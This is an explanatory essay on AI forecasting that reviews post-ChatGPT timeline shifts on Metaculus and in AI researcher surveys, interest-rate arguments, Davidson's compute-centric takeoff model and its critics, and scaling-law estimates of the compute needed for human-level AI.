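# AI forecasting in 2023: timelines after ChatGPT, takeoff models and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

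## How much did AI timelines shorten after ChatGPT?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters usually spread their probability over many years and quote the median, the year by which they think there is a 50% chance that AI will have reached that level. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and over the next year many published medians moved earlier by years or decades.

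Timelines can differ by decades simply because they refer to different events. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI whose wide use would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and a system with large gaps in its abilities might still have that effect. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term from a long-running survey of AI researchers, means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, including physical work. Someone who expects robots to lag behind software can consistently give HLMI a later date than AGI.

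Several forecasters of 2023 started from a model that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had drafted in 2020. Bio Anchors, as it became known, dates TAI by estimating how much computation it would take to train such a system and when a developer could afford that much. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. Cotra took the required amount from biology. A human brain performs something like 10^24 FLOP between birth and adulthood, and evolution may have used around 10^41 to produce that brain. Most of her weight went to estimates in between, for training an artificial network of roughly the brain's size. Those estimates multiply three quantities:

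training FLOP = FLOP per second of the network's experience × number of training examples × seconds of experience per example

The last quantity, the horizon length, greatly affects the total. To illustrate with round numbers, a model that runs at 10^15 FLOP per second and trains on 10^13 examples of one second each needs 10^28 FLOP. If each example has to last about a day (10^5 seconds), because the system must learn to carry out projects and not just predict the next word, the total is 10^33 FLOP.

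The other half of the model projects what developers can afford. Spending on the largest training run grows, the price of a FLOP falls, and better algorithms get more out of each FLOP. Forecasters call training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency "effective compute". Suppose the largest run so far used 10^25 FLOP and the three trends together add half an order of magnitude (a factor of about three) each year. Effective compute would then reach 10^28 FLOP after six years and 10^33 after sixteen, so a disagreement about how machines learn that moves the requirement from 10^28 to 10^33 would move the date by ten years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the median of Cotra's model as 2052. Cotra had already moved her personal median to 2040 in 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

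### The crowd on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' probabilities for future events into a community forecast. Two of its questions became the standard measures of opinion on when AGI will arrive. The easier one, on "weakly general" AI, requires a single system that can pass a modest Turing test (a chat in which judges try to tell it from a person), resolve ambiguous sentences, score well on the maths section of the SAT, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The harder one, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), requires one unified system to pass an adversarial Turing test, show general robotic ability and score highly on a collection of knowledge benchmarks. Forecasters pointed out at the time that even this falls short of automating all human work.

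On 24 March 2023, ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the medians stood a little over two years away for weak AGI and about ten years away for the harder question, as Chris_Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, noted. The harder question had a bumpy history before that:

| When | Median date for the harder question |
|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 |
| October 2021 | 2047 |
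| Spring 2022 | 2036 |
| January 2023 | 2039 |
| March 2023 | about 2033 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 |

A reported fall from mid-2057 to October 2031 within one year is steeper than these readings support, because its starting date is ten years later than the October 2021 figure.

Most of the drop came before ChatGPT, contrary to the popular account that ChatGPT caused it. Between October 2021 and March 2023 the median came forward by about fourteen years, eleven of them by the spring of 2022, at least six months before ChatGPT existed. Some of that drop then reversed, but even measured from the January 2023 reading, the median came forward by only about six years during the months of ChatGPT's rise and GPT-4's release. Commenters under Chris_Leong's post saw the same pattern in the full data, with the median drifting upward through 2021 and then falling steeply from around the turn of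 the year. A separate, older Metaculus question, on whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, shows a similar pattern. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) reports that the probability climbed steeply from January to June 2022 and again after ChatGPT, and was consistently above 95% by autumn 2023.

Early 2022 brought a run of research results, including Google's language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, that few people outside the field could try. A change in who was forecasting may also have played a part. The number of people answering the harder question rose from 284 to 354 in about a month that spring, and the median alone doesn't show whether earlier forecasters changed their minds or newcomers arrived with shorter timelines.

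The crowd's answers were also inconsistent. In March 2023, forecasters on another question estimated that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would arrive about 43 months after weak AGI. Added to the weak-AGI date, that gives superintelligence around the end of 2028, several years before the crowd expected the general AI described in the harder question. These medians are better read as a measure of opinion than as one worked-out view.

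### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016 and 2022, and again between 5 and 24 October 2023 for the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). It collected email addresses for 20,066 people who had published in 2022 at six leading venues (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*). Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 (15%) responded. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that a pilot offered money to one random group of 1,003 people and nothing to another. The paid group responded more often, so AI Impacts offered everyone $50.

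For each milestone, half the respondents gave the number of years until they would assign it a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within fixed horizons, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. The analysts fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for waiting times, to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves and found the year at which the average crossed 50%. That year is not the typical respondent's estimate. People who answered "never" are included with curves that hardly rise, which lowers the average and makes it cross 50% later.

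The survey had two versions of the ultimate milestone. Some respondents predicted the date of HLMI, and others predicted the date of full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
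| FAOL, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The median HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in little more than a year. A change in who answered does not explain the larger shift. The 2022 survey covered only NeurIPS and ICML, but in 2023 respondents from those two venues gave almost the same HLMI date as the others. Enthusiasts do not seem to have dominated the sample either, since only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI might arrive.

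Forecasts for concrete tasks changed much less. Both surveys included 32 identical tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. On average, the date by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do them moved 1.0 year earlier. The dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11. If researchers had learned in 2023 that AI was advancing faster across the board, their forecasts for near-term tasks should have reflected this most clearly, but the large revision came on the most distant and abstract question. ChatGPT may have changed researchers' sense of what remains after the listed tasks. Alternatively, their mood may have changed, which would affect forecasts most where there is the least evidence to check them against. Grace and colleagues do not have the data to distinguish between these explanations.

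The question format shifted answers by more than the year's news did. Respondents given fixed probabilities put the even-odds date for HLMI 17 years away, while those given fixed horizons put it 34 years away. Formats were assigned at random, so the 17-year gap comes from the wording. This makes 2047 much less reliable as an estimate, because a survey using only one format would have reported 2040 or 2057. The change between surveys is less affected. Among people given fixed probabilities in each year, the expected wait for HLMI shrank by about 12.5 years, with a 95% interval of 7.6 to 17.4.

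The gap of about 70 years between the dates for HLMI (2047) and FAOL (2116) is harder to justify. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job at about the same time. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the difference. Respondents were told to assume no major disruption to science when they answered the HLMI question, and they answered the FAOL question after several about particular jobs, including one that asked for an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap. Researchers apparently had no settled belief for the survey to measure, so a reader who quotes only 2047 has picked one of two answers to nearly the same question. The HLMI date does get some support from respondents' estimates of how far their own subfield had come towards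 human level, which gave a median of 19 more years when projected in a straight line.

The researchers expected AI to match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard undergraduate mathematics contest, by about 2033. Their 50% date for solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, "without more input from humans" was in the late 2040s or beyond, just after their date for HLMI. That ordering is incoherent, since HLMI covers every task. Grace and colleagues note that in July 2024, nine months after the survey closed, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Olympiad problems have known answers, as Putnam problems do, so the result suggested that AI might match the best Putnam entrants well before 2033. It is much weaker evidence about when AI will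 solve open problems.

### Three forecasters and a reversal

Averages hide large differences between careful forecasters. In November 2023, Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, brought together three people who had each spent at least hundreds of hours on the question. In *AI Timelines*, he asked them when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years, Cotra gave 13, and Ege Erdil of Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends, gave 40.

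Kokotajlo and Cotra were using the same kind of compute-based model with different inputs. Kokotajlo's estimate of the required training compute was a few orders of magnitude lower, because he gave less weight to comparisons with the brain and thought that long-horizon skills would need only a little long-horizon training on top of a great deal of ordinary next-word prediction. Both recognised that developers could scale up quickly for a few years by spending more on existing chips, after which growth would have to wait for new chip factories. Kokotajlo thought transformative AI would more likely than not arrive during those few years, while Cotra thought it would more likely arrive after them. She added that commercial products had come more slowly than she expected, and that those of 2023 were roughly what she had pictured for 2021.

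Erdil disagreed with Cotra about how much to trust the model. He gave a 50% chance that a compute-based model of this type would prove to capture most of what mattered, in which case he would roughly agree with Cotra. Otherwise, he saw no clear path to AGI and defaulted to much longer timescales. This split explains most of the gap between their medians of 13 and 40 years. Because half his probability was on a much later distribution, his overall median fell near the late end of the Cotra-like one.

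Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies current AI, made the largest public shift in timelines. He told The New York Times in May 2023 that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. That month he estimated 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. His research made people take the reversal seriously, but he offered no model that others could check.

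### What interest rates implied

In January 2023, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed using interest rates to measure expectations about AI, because investors have money at stake and people answering surveys or posting forecasts on websites usually don't. *AGI and the EMH*, their essay, which later won a prize in Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, argued that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be far richer in twenty years or to die before then, and when people save less, borrowers must pay higher rates.

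The Ramsey rule, a standard formula of growth economics, puts this into numbers:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience (including the chance of dying before the money is any use), g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ is the curvature of people's preferences, or how quickly an extra dollar loses value to someone as they get richer. If ρ = 1% and σ = 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 1% + 2% = 3%. If everyone were certain that AI would bring growth of 30% a year, the rate would be 31%. A risk of extinction raises ρ. Someone who sees a 50% chance that humanity ends next year, and otherwise expects the same income, would borrow at any real rate below 100%, because there is a 50% chance that nobody will be left to repay the loan.

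To account for uncertainty, Chow and colleagues also ran a version with probabilities. They used Cotra's 2022 timeline and assumed a 15% chance that transformative AI would end the world and an 85% chance that it would raise growth to 30%. The 30-year real rate came out at 5.9%, compared with 2.8% with no prospect of such AI. The increase is only about three points because an extra dollar is worth little in the boom scenarios, so those scenarios have less effect on bond prices. A 50% chance of transformative AI within five years would have added 13 points. The actual 30-year rate in the United States at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. The economists concluded that either investors did not expect transformative AI within a few decades, or the bond market was badly mispriced and anyone who knew better could profit.

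The main objection is to that last step. *No the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a bet on rising rates pays only if rates rise while money still matters. An investor convinced that AI will soon bring either extinction or vast wealth for all gains nothing from a payout just before either. Such an investor would sensibly spend a little more now, but one person's spending does not move a world capital market. Rates would rise only once tens of millions of ordinary savers saved less, so they reflect the views of the upper middle class more than those of the best-informed people.

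Chow and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They wrote that the bet fails only if AI arrives too suddenly for markets to correct. That assumes ordinary savers will change their minds in time, and their argument includes no reason to expect this. The objection, however, depends on money becoming worthless. Investors who expected property to survive the transition did bet on AI, mostly through shares in companies such as Nvidia. But this further weakens the case for inferring timelines from interest rates, because informed investors had a better bet available. Low rates in January 2023 were therefore weak evidence about whether an upheaval was coming, though they were good evidence that the public did not expect one.

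Andrews and Farboodi later examined US government bond yields before and after 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, from ChatGPT to December 2025. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Under the 2023 argument, they should have risen if each impressive model brought transformative AI closer. The fall was clear for the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their AGI date earlier, but statistically undetectable for the 13 after which they moved it later.

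Read literally, the standard model implies that the average release either lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or cut the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, good or bad, by about 0.1 points. Both are hard to believe as effects of news that AI is advancing faster. Other explanations are compatible with rising growth expectations. AI may shift wealth towards rich households that save more of it, leave holders of safe bonds worse off, or make government debt safer by improving public finances. Andrews and Farboodi say they cannot distinguish among these explanations with their data. The overall result is also statistically fragile, since it rests on 30 events. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, it remains significant with a window of 15 trading days either side of a release, but not with a window of 30.

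The result also depends on which models are included. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added models whose trained weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama, for a total of 47. Long-term yields fell by roughly 0.1 points around releases of closed models and rose by roughly the same amount around releases of open ones, so the combined effect was near zero. Yields in this sample reacted no differently when Metaculus forecasters had moved their AGI dates earlier than when they had moved them later, and those forecasts shifted by similar amounts around open and closed releases. If the bond market responded to AI at all, it was probably to who would profit from the technology or have to borrow to use it, and very little to the date of AGI.

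## How long would AI take to go from automating some cognitive work to automating all of it?

Forecasters who agree on when AGI will arrive can still disagree about how much warning there would be. AI might be able to do a fifth of the world's cognitive work for twenty years before it could do the rest, or it might go from a fifth to all of it in months. Forecasters call this interval takeoff. A fast takeoff would give governments less time to respond to early signs of danger, and safety researchers less time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but can't yet do much harm.

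Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built an economic model to estimate how long this transition would take. He circulated a draft early in 2023, and Open Philanthropy's site has a summary dated 27 June. According to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, Epoch wrote the code and put the model online at takeoffspeeds.com, where visitors can adjust the inputs and see how the forecast changes.

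Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measured takeoff from the year when AI could "readily automate" 20% of cognitive tasks to the year when it could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or does with the brain, so a plumber's diagnosis of a leak counts. Tasks are weighted by their share of the total pay for cognitive tasks in 2020 (Davidson, full *Takeoff speeds report*). "Readily" means that companies would profit from handing the task to AI and could reorganise their work to do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. The definition covers what AI could do, and companies might take much longer to use it.

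The 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as driverless cars might account for 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for labour, so AI that could do 20% of the work could add about $10 trillion a year.

### The effective FLOP gap

Davidson treated takeoff as a distance that developers cross at a certain speed. The distance, which he called the effective FLOP gap, is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks. His median estimate for training AGI, based on Bio Anchors, was 10^36 FLOP using 2020 algorithms. His best guess for the gap was four orders of magnitude (OOMs), or a factor of 10,000, so the 20% stage would take 10^32 FLOP. He considered anything from one to eight OOMs plausible.

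Davidson acknowledged that the evidence for four OOMs is weak. OpenAI used about 300 times as much compute to train its language model GPT-3 as it had used for GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size would take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them. That would require 300 × 300 = 90,000 times as much compute, or about five OOMs.

Data on human brain size suggest a smaller gap. People with brains 10% larger score about 5 IQ points higher on average. A tenfold increase is about 24 successive increases of 10%, so it would add around 120 points if the relationship held far outside the human range. Davidson thought that would be enough to cross the gap. Training a network ten times larger on ten times as much data takes 100 times the compute, so the gap would be about two OOMs.

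Task length suggests a larger gap. Perhaps training on ten-second tasks is enough for the first 20% of work, but the hardest work requires training on month-long tasks. A month is about 260,000 times longer than ten seconds, so this alone would make the gap more than five OOMs. Davidson also capped the gap at about nine OOMs, because he did not believe that a model trained with about 10^27 FLOP, 300 times the compute of the largest existing run, could do 20% of tasks.

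In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an unnamed reviewer of the draft objected to how Davidson combined these figures. AI surpassed the best human Go players while it was still useless at many easier jobs, so the reviewer argued that the gap depends on how much harder some tasks are for AI than others. Comparisons of brain size ignore this because they treat ability as a single scale, so they give only a lower bound on the gap. Someone with several lower bounds should take the highest, but Davidson had averaged them with the other evidence. The objection seems right, and Davidson himself noted that the brain comparison ignores AI's uneven strengths. Without that comparison, the remaining evidence points to a gap of five OOMs or more, and a slower takeoff.

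### How the Full Takeoff Model works

The speed depends on how fast developers can increase the effective compute of the largest training run, through the same three factors as in Bio Anchors:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Software here means algorithmic efficiency. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model runs in short time steps. At each step, it calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and converts it into the share of tasks that AI can do. It then calculates how much money, human research and AI labour go into raising the three factors before the next step.

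In the model, investment grows at roughly its existing rate until AI can automate about 6% of tasks. Investors then recognize AI's economic value, and spending accelerates. Global spending on AI chips doubles about every three years, and the share of those chips used for the largest training run triples each year until it hits a limit. The growth in this share matters most when the gap is small, because a developer who can quickly move ten times as many existing chips onto one training run crosses a full order of magnitude without any research.

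Research improves the other two factors, and Davidson used past data to estimate by how much. Each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research produces about 5 doublings of FLOP per dollar, while each doubling of cumulative spending on software research produces about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. After wake-up, cumulative software spending grows by 25% a year, so efficiency grows by 25% × 1.25 = 31% a year and doubles about every 2.2 years. Hardware responds more slowly. Growth in annual spending on hardware research rises from about 4% to 17%, but the cumulative total is already so large that its growth takes about eight years to reach 10%.

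Automation then adds a feedback loop. Suppose AI takes over a share x of all tasks. The people who used to do them move to the remaining tasks, each of which gets 1/(1−x) times as much human labour. If AI at least keeps pace on its own tasks, total output rises by that factor. Companies can run many copies of an AI, so its output per task will probably rise much further, but the tasks that still need people hold back the total. The model combines tasks with a standard formula from economics:

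total output = (average of each task's output^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ (rho) sets how badly slow tasks hold back the rest. When it is negative, even unlimited output on the automated tasks leaves total output finite, and the increase lies between two limits:

1/(1−x) ≤ increase in output ≤ 1/(1−x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

Davidson's best guess for ρ was −0.5, which makes the exponent 1 + 2 = 3. If AI automates half of all tasks, output rises by a factor of between 1/0.5 = 2 and 2^3 = 8. The range is 1.25 to 1.95 at 20% automation and 4 to 64 at 75%, so most of the acceleration comes late in takeoff.

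The model applies the same formula to research, so AI that does half the tasks in chip design or algorithm research at least doubles the research done each year. It also assumes that some tasks can only be done by physical equipment. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AI workers with no new equipment would raise GDP about sixfold and hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, the computers that run experiments count as equipment.

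### From eight years to three

Davidson's estimate changed several times as he added these parts:

| Version of the estimate | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, human investment only | 8 |
| Full model, human investment only | about 12 |
| Full model with AI automation | about 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations | about 3 |

The first row is the four-OOM gap divided by an average speed of half an OOM a year. The full model adds four years because it treats human investment more carefully and includes bottlenecks that the simple calculation left out. Automation then makes crossing the gap about 2.5 times faster.

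The last reduction comes from uncertainty about the inputs. Epoch ran a Monte Carlo simulation of the model, with 10,000 runs whose inputs were drawn at random from ranges Davidson chose. A draw with a low requirement for AGI can't also have a very wide gap, because AI would then already be doing a noticeable share of the world's work. Discarding such combinations lowered the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. Some draws also made AI research easier to automate than other work, so AI was already speeding up its own development when takeoff began. Takeoff lasted 0.8 years at the 10th percentile and 12.5 years at the 90th.

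Davidson's simulations gave a median of 2043 for the year when AI could automate all cognitive tasks. Bio Anchors gave 2053 with the same distribution of training requirements. The difference comes mostly from AI's help with research and from higher spending on training. When Davidson lowered the median training requirement from 10^36 to about 10^31 FLOP, the date moved to 2033.7 and takeoff shortened to 1.7 years. The training requirement for AGI affected takeoff speed more than any other input, including the gap between the requirements for partial and full automation. It was also the largest uncertainty in Bio Anchors.

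A wider gap makes takeoff slower but brings AGI sooner, because AI starts helping with research earlier. If AGI needs 10^36 FLOP, AI reaches the 20% stage at 10^32 FLOP with a gap of four orders of magnitude, but at 10^30 FLOP, years earlier, with a gap of six. The wider gap lengthens the interval from 20% to 100%, but the interval starts so much earlier that it also ends earlier. When Davidson shortened takeoff by two years in the model, AGI came about three years later.

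Part of this effect arises because the code also scales the requirements for easy tasks with the gap. Widening the gap from four orders of magnitude to six lowers the requirement for 5% automation from about 10^30.6 to 10^27.9 FLOP, so investors increase their spending sooner. The trade-off also may not hold if whatever widens the gap has other effects. If takeoff is slow because AI is hard to fit into real workplaces, the same difficulty might limit its use in research and delay AGI too.

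### Criticisms and replies

Davidson's model assumes that each AI is put to use as soon as it is developed. He accepted that delays would slow takeoff, but expected them to be short in AI research and chip production, where companies face fewer regulations and no wary customers. He also thought that his one-year limit on reorganising work, which narrows the gap, partly accounted for delays. The draft's reviewer doubted that a narrower gap could stand in for a delay. Even a short minimum delay would eventually cap the speed of progress, because progress can keep accelerating without limit only if each improvement is used almost immediately. This objection applies much more strongly to the very fast growth at the end of takeoff than to the estimate that the whole takeoff would last several years.

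Sudden breakthroughs would shorten takeoff. The reviewer would not have been shocked if a new prompting method or network design had taken AI "over the finish line" within a few years. The model can't represent such a jump, because it treats all software progress as gradually reducing the compute needed. Davidson put the chance of a large discontinuity around human level at about 6%. Partly for that reason, he added about ten percentage points to the chance that takeoff would last less than a year. He also lengthened his other estimates by about 30% to allow for delays. His personal median stayed at three years, with a 10th percentile of 0.3 years and a 90th of 20.

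The reviewer also asked Davidson to account for the gains from letting a trained model think for longer. OpenAI had found that generating 100 answers to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as using a model 30 times larger. The draft's standard settings left these gains out. Davidson found that including them brought AGI about five years closer in his best-guess scenario, and the published simulations account for them. Including them was a good decision, since from late 2024 the leading models were "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

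Trent Kannegieter made the case for longer timelines in *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023*. His first argument was about data, which the model leaves out. AI-generated text was filling the internet and might degrade models trained on it, and copyright suits might make other material unavailable. Davidson agreed with the general direction but replied that synthetic data might be better than random text from the internet. Kannegieter answered that such data would still have to match the real world in its details and overall distribution.

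Kannegieter also argued that models like those of 2020 lacked abstract reasoning and that more compute would not fix this. Davidson thought abstract reasoning might come with scale. The progress of reasoning models since then is evidence against a long pause. But that progress depended heavily on new training methods as well as compute, so Kannegieter was partly right that scale alone would not be enough.

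His most easily checked argument was that research is hard to divide among many workers. The model accounts for duplicated work by raising research effort to a power. With the default power of 0.7, doubling the effort produces 2^0.7 = 1.6 times the progress. Kannegieter lowered the power to 0.1, an extreme value at which doubling the effort speeds up research by only 7%. With the site's best-guess settings, this moved full automation from 2040 to 2045, a small delay for such a large change. Commenters added that the penalty for duplicated work may not fully apply to an AI assistant, because it makes every researcher faster instead of adding new researchers.

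Kokotajlo, the forecaster with the shortest timeline in Habryka's discussion, thought that Davidson's model predicted progress that was too slow. Historical data suggested about 2.5 doublings of software efficiency for each doubling of research spending, but Davidson had halved this to 1.25 because he assumed that progress would be slower towards AGI than on narrow measures. Kokotajlo restored the higher figure, lowered the requirement for AGI to 3 × 10^29 FLOP and cut the gap to two orders of magnitude. With these settings, the model predicted that AI would automate 32% of AI research by 2026 and that growth would become explosive in mid-2028. Davidson had called his assumption conservative, and estimated that a more aggressive one would bring AGI two to five years closer.

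### How fast has software improved?

Davidson's assumption implied that software efficiency would double every 2.5 years before wake-up, or grow about 1.3-fold a year. Later evidence suggests this was much too slow. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about sixfold a year, so efficiency has been doubling every four and a half months.

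They first combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability number for each model. They then fitted a simple relationship:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

The slope k describes how much a model gains from extra compute, and b describes the quality of its algorithms. Models of different sizes within a generation of Meta's Llama share a training recipe, so comparing them isolates k, which averaged 0.168 across three generations. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

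At Davidson's rate, software alone would take 33 years to cross a gap of four OOMs. At sixfold a year, it would take about five, even without extra spending or help from AI. A training run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would be equivalent to about 5 × 10^26 FLOP with 2020 algorithms at the slower rate, and about 5 × 10^30 at the faster one. The second figure is about a twentieth of the 10^32 FLOP at which AI does 20% of cognitive tasks in the model.

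However, that calculation depends on an uncertain estimate. Ho and colleagues put the yearly saving at a factor of 1 to 50, mostly because the slopes differed across the three Llama generations. Compounded over six years, that range runs from no gain to a more than ten-billion-fold gain. Improvement on benchmarks may also overstate progress towards doing whole jobs, which is why Davidson chose a low rate.

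Treating software as a fixed multiplier has a deeper problem, which is that better algorithms may save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. The draft's reviewer cited evidence of this from the change in language model design from LSTMs to transformers. Extrapolating that evidence from runs of 10^24 FLOP to runs of 10^36 implied that a fixed multiplier would understate the gain about 150-fold. Ho and colleagues recognised the same possibility but had too little data to test it.

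In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* had earlier guessed that software drove about half of the previous five years' progress. If outsiders have increasingly overestimated the compute of new models, calculations like that of Ho and colleagues understate how much of the improvement came from algorithms. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits Davidson's assumption that the need to run experiments can slow software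 progress.

Overall progress has also accelerated. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its combined index of benchmarks grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. This is not clear evidence of Davidson's feedback loop, because the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, and human researchers could have produced the speedup by finding a better training method.

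### The AI Futures Project's models

Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* and has built forecasting models. Its AI Futures Model keeps Davidson's central mechanism, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, but measures progress by time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that it can complete at a given success rate. Forecasters can observe the trend in time horizons, whereas they can't observe how much compute AGI will need. They must still guess how long a horizon AI needs before it can take over research.

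Forecasts of this kind are very sensitive to recent data. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, set the horizon to double every month in a forecasting model and left the other settings unchanged. The model then gave January 2027 as the date by which an AI could automate all AI research. This was a test of the model rather than a forecast, because the post's author did not expect the doubling time to stay constant.

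The project's own forecast is not much later. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 reports that all its forecasters thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Until then, even the forecaster with the shortest timeline had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The main evidence for the revision was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. Davidson had to infer the strength of that effect from general economic data, so a direct estimate is an improvement, but one laboratory is a narrow basis for such a large revision.

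The authors also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In that case, the two milestones would be at most a year apart if the first arrives in 2027. In 2023, Davidson had similarly expected less than a year between AGI and AI far beyond human ability, because a developer with enough compute to train AGI could also run enough copies of it to increase the labour in software research more than tenfold.

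## Can scaling laws say when AI will match human experts?

Davidson took his estimate of the compute needed for AGI from Bio Anchors, and this input affected his results the most. In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch proposed a way to estimate the compute needed without comparing computers to brains. Their Direct Approach starts from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a language model's error from its size and the amount of data used to train it. They used these formulas to calculate how small the error would have to be before an expert could no longer tell the model's writing from a person's.

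Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, assumed that "indistinguishability implies competence". If an expert can't tell an AI's scientific papers from those of human scientists, the AI must be at least as good at producing them, because the expert could use any weakness to identify it. The converse doesn't hold, since a Go program can be far stronger than any human and still play recognisably odd moves. They defined an AI's k-performance as the average amount of output a judge needs to identify it as the AI. A chess program with a k-performance of 250 moves would be very hard to tell from a grandmaster in a single game, because nearly all games end sooner.

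### From prediction error to a convincing paper

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models at DeepMind and fitted what became known as the Chinchilla law, after the large model they trained to test their results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of the model's average error in predicting each successive token (a word or piece of a word). N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as N grows, and the third shrinks as D grows. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Hoffmann and colleagues interpreted it as the entropy of text, the unpredictability that no predictor could remove.

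On that interpretation, the other two terms measure how far the model's probabilities are from those of human text. Statisticians call this quantity the KL divergence, and it is also the average evidence that each token gives an ideal judge, who knows both sets of probabilities exactly. Such a judge starts at even odds and reads until 90% sure, which takes evidence of log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). The judge is right nine times in ten, so the average net evidence is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2 = 1.76 nats. People need more text than an ideal judge, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiplied by a slowdown factor:

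tokens needed = 1.76 × slowdown / reducible loss

The reducible loss is L minus E. Epoch AI set the median slowdown at 53.1 in its interactive version of the model.

The example below is illustrative and does not appear in the paper. It uses Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. (Epoch's page prints A = 306, apparently a misprint. Using that value would cut the final answer by a little more than half.) Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its reducible loss is 0.08 + 0.16, or about 0.25 nats per token. An ideal judge would need about 7 tokens to identify it, and a judge 53 times slower would need about 380, or a few paragraphs.

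Now suppose the AI has to remain convincing for 20,000 tokens, close to the median of Epoch's default range. Its reducible loss would have to fall to about 0.0047 nats, 1/53 of Chinchilla's. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. With the most compute-efficient combination of model size and data, reaching this loss would take about 8 × 10^34 FLOP, over a hundred billion times as much as training Chinchilla took.

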